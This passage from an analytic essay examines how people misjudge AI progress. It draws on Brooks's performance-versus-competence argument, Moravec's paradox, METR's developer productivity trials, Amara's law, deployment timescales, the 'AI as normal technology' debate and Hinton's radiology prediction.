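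Urban and Krugman contradict each other less than they seem to. Most of what overwhelms the man from 1750 already existed by 1965, including fast cars, transatlantic flights, televised sport and old recordings. He would probably have been just as overwhelmed in 1965 as in 2015, so we can't use his reaction to measure how much changed in the fifty years between. His shock could be justified even if Krugman is right that change has slowed since 1940.

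### What the stories have in common

Each story has an observer, a machine, a gap in the observer's knowledge, and a conclusion about what the observer can foresee. Krugman's kitchens differ slightly because his visitors try to cook instead of making predictions, and he uses their trouble to measure change. Everyone who tells such a story already knows how history turned out, and can pick the observer, machine and period to suit the conclusion.

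A small change in the period can reverse the result. According to the Davidson Institute, scientists worked out the physics behind air conditioning in the mid-nineteenth century, while the machines date from the early twentieth. A physicist who received Yudkowsky's sketch in 1880 would have had a fair chance of understanding it. The choice of observer usually matters less. Knowledge at Wharton describes a talk in which Urban retold his story with George Washington as the man from 1750. The change makes no difference, because Urban decides how his traveller reacts and uses nothing particular to Washington.

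Stories about time travellers nearly always feature a machine that succeeded, and leave out the failed machines that people were right to doubt. In 1957 the refrigerator maker Frigidaire displayed a Kitchen of the Future with what Eichler Network's *Kitchen Liberation* describes as an electronic recipe file. It was supposed to select, prepare and mix the ingredients for a cake, so that the housewife only had to put it in the oven. Popular Science (2010) describes a "dream refrigerator" from the same decade, a half-size model with several doors, which never reached the market. *Kitchen technologies Promises and Alibis* argues more broadly that the postwar "Kitchens of Tomorrow" offered an escape from housework that was never going to come.

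Suppose a sceptic in 1957 dismissed a hundred proposed inventions, and ninety of them came to nothing. A writer who wants a story about how blind sceptics are will choose from the other ten, so the story will make the sceptic look foolish even though she was usually right.

A real visit to the future could mislead people in the same way. If Brooks's time machine had taken an engineer from 1950 to 1985 and put him on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, he would have gone home expecting everyone to cross the Atlantic in three and a half hours. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and no passenger has been able to cross that quickly since.

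The stories also tend to exaggerate how much of the observer's knowledge is useless. An iPhone obeys Newton's laws of motion, so Newton could have predicted how fast it would fall if dropped, and that it could not rise without pushing something else down. He could even have partly understood how it counts steps, because its sensor contains a tiny weight on springs that shifts when the phone speeds up or slows down. People in the eleventh century knew that a wet cloth cools as it dries, and an air conditioner also cools by evaporation. Brooks's flight researchers are the most striking case, because they abandoned aerodynamics, the most useful thing they had. Otto Lilienthal was already making successful glides in the 1890s, and they would have learned more by visiting him than by riding in the 747.

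A time-transport argument can show that a certain kind of error is possible. If somebody claims that an intelligent person can always see what a machine will do, the air conditioner is a good counterexample, because we know which physics people in the eleventh century lacked. The imaginary details add no evidence. Brooks invented the scene in which Newton holds a phone and guesses that it would make gold, so the story's only evidence is that Newton knew nothing about batteries or electronics.

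Stories about time travellers can't show how often people misjudge a technology, or whether they usually expect too much or too little. In Brooks's examples, Newton expects too much of a phone, while engineers at the Moore School expect too little of cheap computers. Lists of real cases have the same weakness when the person making the argument picks them. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Yudkowsky, argues that important inventions very often seem decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrive. A reader replied on the discussion site MetaFilter that AI had had the opposite problem, because people had been promising it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky and the reader can both cite real examples, but neither has counted the cases.

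### A version that can be checked

A forecaster who wants something to count can replace the imaginary traveller with written predictions, such as what well-informed people in 2017 or 2020 said the world would be like by now. The forecaster then doesn't have to guess how anyone would have reacted, and nobody can improve the predictions in hindsight.

The checker should choose these people for what they knew at the time, before finding out how well they did. The checker should also read all their dated predictions, not only the famous ones, and decide in advance what would make each one true. Expecting a machine that never arrived and failing to expect one that did are both errors. Counting both lets the checker see which way people tended to err, which can't be learned from any story about Newton.

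Comparing predictions from 2017 with those from 2020 would also help measure the gap in knowledge. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model that Yudkowsky calls a big leap forward in the Bankless interview. Writers in 2017 had nothing like it to examine. If writers in 2020 predicted today's chatbots much better but did no better on robots, having seen GPT-3 would be a likely reason. If they did no better on chatbots either, the problem would be how they reasoned from what they saw.

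Written records still leave gaps. Brooks didn't mention large language models in 2017, but that doesn't mean he would have denied that they could succeed. Surveys avoid some of this uncertainty by asking everyone the same direct question. But if a hundred people in 2017 all missed the rise of language models, they may have done so for the same reason, and counting their mistakes as a hundred separate failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A fair check therefore needs predictions from several fields and several starting years.

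## Why do people take a demonstration for a general ability?

In Brooks's story, Newton misjudges a phone that is working in front of him. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they see a real machine succeed at one task and assume it can do related tasks. Brooks calls this mistaking performance for competence.

Inferring a general ability from one demonstration usually works when we judge other people. Brooks writes in MIT Technology Review that if a stranger in a foreign city gives you clear directions, you assume you can also ask her how to pay for the bus. You are probably right, because hardly anyone learns a city's streets without finding out how its buses work. But a machine can learn the streets without learning anything else about the city.

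### The Frisbee photograph

Brooks points out that if someone tells you a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you would expect them to know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, whether they can eat it, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Software in 2017 could give the photograph the same label, but it couldn't answer any of these questions because it could only label photographs. Brooks thought the software was very useful to search engines, but he objected to people assuming that it could do the rest because it could label the photograph.

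Current AI models can answer all of these questions, so the example is out of date. But machines' abilities are still uneven, and success at a hard task does not guarantee success at an easy one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time. People get 90.1%, according to R&D World.

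The medal and the clock score may belong to different models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It tested leading models on 85 questions about pictures. In one kind of question, the viewer traces a rope through a tangle and lists the labelled points along it. In another, the viewer counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, got 3. Yet models of this kind come close to the maximum on several widely used image tests.

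The models did better when they could write and run their own image-analysis programs, but still scored only 24.7% to 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that nobody can answer at a glance, and used only five of each kind. Their test shows that a large gap existed, but not how often it would matter in ordinary use. They did not test any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

Gaps like this can close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can work out without instructions. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9%. Treating the earlier failure as a lasting limit would have been a mistake, as is treating one success as a general ability.

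Even one model's success on a task is a poor guide to another's. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares seven models on about 100 programming tasks. The scores of the top two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had a correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. Their scores differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, and each model won some of those.

### Suitcase words

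Words that carry many meanings make the mistake easier. Brooks calls them "suitcase words", a term he took from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives "think" and "intelligence" as examples, and two years later Brooks used "learning". Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and learning to write computer code is very different from learning your way around a city.

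People who read that a machine has learned something tend to picture a person learning it, which was badly wrong in 2017. Engineers had to prepare data and design a structure for each new problem, and a small change in the rules of Go would have disrupted the play of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players. A single model can now write code, discuss a contract and describe a photograph, so Brooks's description of separate engineering for each problem no longer holds. But machines and people still learn very differently. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

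Researchers can also mislead themselves with such words. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, including the "wishful mnemonic". The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term in 1976 for names like "UNDERSTAND" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He advised them to use the name "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that the program understood something.

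Mitchell adds to Brooks's account by extending McDermott's complaint to tests. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension. A program may then outscore people by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and reporters may claim, as CNN did, that "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Such a report uses the researchers' own terms, so it repeats an exaggeration already present in the test's name.

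### First steps

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, called this the first-step fallacy, borrowing the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it count every improvement in a program as progress towards human-level AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

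Brooks's distinction concerns what a machine can do today. Even people who know exactly what the machine can't do can commit the first-step fallacy, by assuming that the same approach will eventually produce the missing abilities. In Mitchell's examples, people described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger.

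Deep Blue and Watson did not lead to general-purpose AI. GPT-3 was a step towards more general machines, because larger and better-trained successors of the same broad type can now do many things it could not, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. But this doesn't justify inferring a general ability from one demonstration. A person who saw only one impressive paragraph from GPT-3 in 2020 had little reason to expect today's models. Someone who had checked whether larger models kept improving across many different tasks had much better reason to expect them.

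Dreyfus was right to doubt that early successes showed the way to human-level AI, but he was too ready to assume that an early difficulty would last. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots have since played it.

Mitchell also rejects the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that people's abstract concepts grow out of bodily experience, and that reasoning may not be separable from emotion. This adds psychological support to Brooks's doubts about the paper-clip machine, because it gives a reason to think that a machine without ordinary human common sense could not be superintelligent. But machines can evidently do a lot of intellectual work without bodies. Programs now hold conversations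 and write software, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Some of the abilities machines still lack may depend on acting in the world. Zhang and colleagues, for example, think people solve their picture puzzles by moving their eyes, forming a guess and looking again.

### Moravec's paradox

The remaining fallacy on Mitchell's list is that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had spent a billion years refining perception and movement, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seemed hard only because people weren't yet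 good at it.

The paradox explains why people overestimate machines after seeing a demonstration. When they see a machine do something that only clever people can do, they suppose that it could easily do what any child can. But Mitchell's list of things that are easy for people and hard for machines includes carrying on a conversation, which machines now do well. Her examples of walking down a crowded street and making sense of a scene have held up better.

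In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, who later co-founded Mechanize, defends a revised version of the paradox. He points out that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would fill about 100 terabytes. Our genes therefore can't encode our skills directly. Evolution must have shaped how the brain learns, and Erdil thinks it did this best for skills that are both very old and important for survival. Newer skills vary more between people, so he expects automation to come sooner for skills with a wide gap between typical and outstanding performers, such as mathematics.

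In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. So far events have followed that order. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts AI's successes in mathematics with a Stanford figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot the results. Researchers instead talk about football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search, which is the reverse. They ignore noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, and predicting share prices, which is hard for both. Leaving out those two groups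 makes it look as if people and machines have opposite strengths. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post, reaches the milder conclusion that how hard a task is for people is just a poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

Narayanan also notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book. So people can attribute a task's difficulty to evolution when the actual obstacle is that chips are too slow.

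Narayanan is right that the paradox is not a general law. Erdil's forecast is better evidence than a list of familiar examples because he made it in advance. It doesn't confirm his explanation, though, because mathematics and programming also have plenty of written data and many answers that a computer can check, while plumbing has neither. Narayanan suggests that a lack of reliable checks may limit AI's reasoning in fields like law, which would predict much the same order without appealing to evolution.

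Results in physics partly support his distinction between closed problems and open-ended work. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 46 of 168 attempts at complete research tasks. Experts who read the attempts attributed the failures more to a lack of rigour, such as checking a result by circular reasoning, than to a lack of knowledge. Models are much better at well-defined problems than their published scores suggest. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found errors in all six benchmarks they audited, and that 63% of the supposed model mistakes they examined were due to faults in the benchmarks.

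### Programmers who misjudged their own tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who use AI every day judge it better than people who only see demonstrations. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, an AI-assisted code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

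Before they began, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts were even further off. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers were fairly good at telling which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was in judging what AI contributed. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their large, complicated projects so well that AI had less to add.

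Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but it typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A programmer who can write the core can normally do the rest, so anyone who judged the agent by its core solution would overestimate it in the way Brooks describes.

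The trial was small, and the programmers reported their own working times, though most also recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise from it. AI might well have saved time on a new project or for someone working on unfamiliar code.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers (including 10 from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

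METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, although METR had also cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a time saving of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This fits METR's explanation, since the missing tasks were probably those AI would have helped with most.

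The slowdown of early 2025 therefore does not describe later tools well. METR regards its newer data as only very weak evidence of how much had changed, and is redesigning the experiment. The finding that people misjudge AI's help is harder to dismiss, because it concerns users as well as models. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of the seven, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

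### Who gains from exaggeration?

Brooks blames AI researchers, and especially their press offices, for claiming progress on everything a suitcase word covers when they have made progress on only one part of it. He offers no data, but Mitchell gives examples from IBM. An executive there boasted that Watson needed only seconds to read every medical text ever written, and the company claimed on its website that Watson understood context and nuance in seven languages. A few examples can't show how common such claims are, but these came from a company that was selling the product.

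Companies can also give a flattering impression without saying anything false. In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI praised its "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Vellum noticed that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI included this result in its table but didn't mention it in the accompanying text. The problem can be worse with robots, since a company may stage a demonstration or have a person control the robot remotely.

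Productivity figures raise the same difficulty. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that staff in Anthropic's internal study estimated a large gain in their own productivity, and that code changes per engineer rose. More changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, followed 22,000 programmers and found that individuals' gains persisted, while bugs and time spent on review grew several times faster. Faros also has an interest in what it reports, because customers who worry about such problems may buy its software.

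Critics of AI gain when it fails in a striking way. Narayanan openly says that much of his writing rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, so his reputation would suffer if it isn't. When Fortune covered the first METR trial, it connected a result from 16 programmers to broader claims about AI and productivity, including that skilled workers may benefit less. The errors in the physics benchmarks also made AI look worse than it was, though carelessness would explain them as well as any motive.

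Incentives can't explain everything, however. The programmers in METR's first trial had no AI product to sell, and METR offered the outside experts up to $50, or $100 in about a third of cases, for an accurate forecast. Both groups still expected AI to save a lot of time, when it actually slowed the work down.

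## What do past technologies show about the speed of change?

A forecaster who judges today's machines correctly must still estimate how fast they will improve and spread. Most forecasters look to earlier technologies. Brooks starts with Amara's law, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It comes from Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future in Palo Alto.

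### Amara's law and GPS

Brooks's main example in MIT Technology Review is GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its forces could deliver munitions precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled several times in the 1980s, and the military first used it for this purpose in 1991, in the war against Iraq. Brooks's watch now uses GPS to record which side of the street he runs on. GPS also helps synchronise the American electricity grid, and it is used to track prisoners on parole and to determine which seed to plant in which part of a field.

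GPS illustrates the second half of the law well, since nobody in 1978 foresaw most of these uses. It is a weaker example of the first half, because Brooks doesn't cite anyone who expected too much of GPS early on, and the near-cancellations suggest that many officials expected too little.

The law is also impossible to test until someone puts dates on "short run" and "long run". Suppose people in 1978 had expected GPS to guide bombs by 1988. They would have been wrong, and a believer in the law could call this a typical short-run overestimate. But if they had expected nothing by 1988 and GPS had been a great success, the believer could say that ten years was the long run. Brooks asks "How long is the long term?" AI had been a field for 61 years when he wrote the essay, and he still thought people were overestimating it.

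Failed technologies pose a similar problem for Amara's law. Brooks notes that every company formed to commercialise the Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed, had shut down by August 2026. Taken literally, the law implies that people are still underestimating the Hyperloop. A test of the law would have to set the periods in advance, say five and twenty-five years, and include forecasts about technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded. The law would hold if most of the five-year forecasts were too high and most of the twenty-five-year forecasts were too low.

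### How exponential growth ends

When Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory, he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups. To show sponsors how fast things were changing, he listed the storage available in an iPod for $400 or less: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Then he extended the series a few years and asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

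If storage had doubled every year after 2007, an iPod in 2017 would have held 160 × 2¹⁰ gigabytes, or about 160,000. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of 640.

Part of the error came from misreading the series. Storage doubled four times in five years, or once every fifteen months. At that rate, it would have doubled eight more times by 2017 and reached about 41,000 gigabytes. A forecaster who read the series correctly would still have been wrong by a factor of 160, because the growth had stopped and fitting the curve more carefully would not have revealed that.

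Brooks says exponential growth can end because it hits a physical limit or because there is no longer an economic reason to continue. A forecaster who knows the physical limit can count the doublings that remain. Suppose engineers could make the parts of a chip eight times narrower before quantum effects spoiled them. They could then fit 64 times as many into the same area, which is six doublings, or twelve years at two years each. The data may also show growth slowing before it ends. The number of components on a chip kept doubling for fifty years, but each doubling took one year at the start and more than two by the end.

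A forecaster can check whether demand is running out by asking what a buyer would do with the next doubling. A song takes up about four megabytes, so 160,000 gigabytes would hold 40 million songs, enough to play nonstop for 300 years. Anyone could have worked that out in 2007, but it was harder to know whether people would want the space for something else, such as films, or would stop storing music and stream it. The engineers in Brooks's story about the Moore School couldn't imagine why anyone would want a 40-cent computer, so a forecaster's failure to think of a use doesn't show that there won't be one.

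The same two questions apply to any rising curve in AI, including the length of the tasks that models can complete. It is hard to say how much useful intellectual work would be enough for everybody. If that curve flattens soon, the cause seems more likely to be a shortage of chips, electricity, data or money than a shortage of customers.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people get dates wrong because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

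| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | Some of his cases |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, standard artificial neuron by 1960, breakthrough in labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype | No fixed length | Expert systems, nanotechnology, blockchain, the metaverse, AI agents |
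| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969, and its free relative Linux, begun in 1991; self-driving cars, on a German motorway in 1987 |
| Reshaping the world economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Once a research idea works, researchers often rush to build on it, and major improvements arrive every six months or so. People then assume that everything else will improve at that pace. Hype can spread even faster. Brooks says that San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, but that a year later almost all the AI advertisements on them were about agents. He also remembers a clothing company that advertised the nanotechnology in its trousers.

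In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his own research, a paper on robot map-making that he presented in 1985. A robot that wanders around gradually loses track of its position, but when it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct its estimates of where it has been since. A team from Toulouse presented the same idea at the same conference. Hundreds of people then worked on the method, which Brooks's present company depends on, but it took about thirty years to start becoming practical.

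These cases show that long delays are common. They are weaker support for the particular numbers, because Brooks chooses the start and end dates. He ends the Linux case in 2012, when Microsoft adopted it, but Microsoft sold a competing system, so it was bound to be among the last to do so. Shipping containers are a poor example of the fifty-year rule. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and by the 1980s loading loose cargo by hand had largely vanished from the big ports of rich countries.

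Language models are also a difficult case for Brooks. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, dates the key paper behind them to June 2017. ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and had 100 million users within about two months. Brooks can fairly reply that the 2017 paper built on decades of earlier work, and that using a chatbot is not the same as reorganising a business around one. But nearly every invention builds on earlier work, so anyone can get a longer interval by choosing an earlier starting point.

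### Old bombers and electric motors

Machines last a long time, and owners rarely replace one that works. The US Air Force still flies B-52H bombers, the last of which was built in 1962, and in 2017 it expected to keep them until at least 2040. Most factories run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that replaced electromechanical relays from 1968 onwards. Technicians still program them as if they were wiring relays, and one big manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Even Tesla was advertising for such technicians when he wrote the essay.

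The B-52 is an extreme case, though. The B-58, another American bomber of the period, served only from 1960 to 1970. Examples drawn only from equipment still in use will overstate how long equipment usually lasts.

Electricity in factories is a better example because the delay had a different cause. The economic historian Paul David described it in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not made workers more productive. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

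The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of crowding them around the shafts, and could stop one without stopping the rest. To benefit fully, owners needed new single-storey buildings and new ways of organising work. Around 1900, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half, and factory productivity rose sharply over the next decade.

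A better motor in 1900 would not have shortened this delay much, because the motors were already good enough. In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applies the comparison to AI. If he is right, companies will gain little from fitting AI into jobs designed for people, and much more once they redesign the work. New companies could move faster, since they have no old ways of working to replace.

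### Rockets that spread quickly

Some hardware spreads much faster than Brooks's rules suggest. Brooks himself gives the example of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years. By January 2026, eight years later, the total was 582. Brooks calculates that the total grew by 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. He says he did not foresee it.

About half of those launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, mainly satellites for its Starlink internet service, so the company didn't have to wait for outside customers to change their plans. Brooks mentions an even faster case, the V-2. Germany launched 3,172 armed V-2s in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe, after more than a thousand test flights. Again, the organisation that wanted the rockets also controlled their production. Hardware may be slow to spread mainly when many owners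 each have to decide to buy it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general view of AI on the slow spread of earlier inventions in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI has to go through the usual stages, in which researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

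Different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster progress in the first does little to speed up the last. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, therefore tell readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. Their forecast is about how slowly people and institutions change. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

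A list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, supports the forecast. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine the speed of change. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own improvement. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These doctors and legal professionals didn't have to wait for an employer to buy a special system.

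Narayanan and Kapoor cite different figures for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys can't have measured the same behaviour in similar groups of doctors, so a forecaster should check each survey's questions before relying on it.

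Figures for the whole population are consistent with both views. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, though they cost far more. But AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, from which researchers estimated a rise in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures are a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming that AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it. Programmers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI but were slower, which is a reason to be careful with that assumption.

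Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They offer this as a sign that habits change slowly, but add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Since a single software update removed much of the barrier, some of what looks like deep resistance may only be the result of a badly designed menu.

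The two sides also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters. AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. It argues that if AI companies use their own models to build better ones, cautious hospitals can't hold them back, any more than slow customers could hold back SpaceX. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models would still run into obstacles outside the lab, such as regulation and the need for real-world experiments.

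The evidence from hospitals and factories supports Narayanan and Kapoor on wages, prices and jobs, where many separate organisations have to change. It is much less informative about how fast AI can improve inside the companies that make it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

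### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared a radiologist to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet.

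Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction, which was only about what the programs could do, from his advice. The advice made sense only if hospitals would also use the programs widely and then need fewer radiologists.

Hinton was partly right about capability, as AI can now help to read scans and draft reports. But Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, warns that even a program that beats skilled radiologists on average will make some mistakes that a person would not. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images. According to The Decoder, he admits that he focused too narrowly and expected the change too soon, but still thinks he was right about the direction.

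Deployment has been slower and has taken a different form. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a tumour. So hospitals mostly give AI to radiologists as an aid. One company's program writes the conclusions of their reports and, according to its co-founder, saves them nearly an hour a shift. Checking a program's work can also be hard, because the radiologist has to find a few errors among many correct answers.

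The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, contrary to what Hinton's advice implied. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% on the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Government forecasters expect radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

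Better software didn't reduce the number of radiology jobs for two main reasons. Radiologists do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. And caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made imaging cheaper and faster. If software had cut the time per scan by a fifth, 25% more scans would have taken the same total time as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

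AI may have slowed hiring despite these figures. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. The jobs also may not be safe for good. Congress could change the payment rule, and Christoph Herpfer, an economist who sees radiology as a reassuring example for other jobs, makes an exception for AGI.

Hinton's advice was still bad, and the harm was predictable. Radiologists often train for five or six years, so a hospital that stopped training them in 2016 would have had fewer new radiologists by about 2022. The physician who wrote about Hinton in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

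### Choosing what to compare AI with

Radiology, rockets and electric motors offer different lessons about AI. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 how to choose among such comparisons. Psychologists call a forecast based on the details of the case at hand an inside view, and one based on how similar cases turned out an outside view. The similar cases make up a reference class.

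The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described designing a school curriculum with some colleagues. Their estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member of the team about similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

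In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson used four past leaps in the speed of growth as a reference class for AI: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Brain size once doubled every 34 million years. The human population then doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Each new stage was roughly 57 to 267 times as fast as the last. Another leap of that size would bring the doubling time down to between 3 and 14 weeks. Hanson expected a doubling time of a week to a month.

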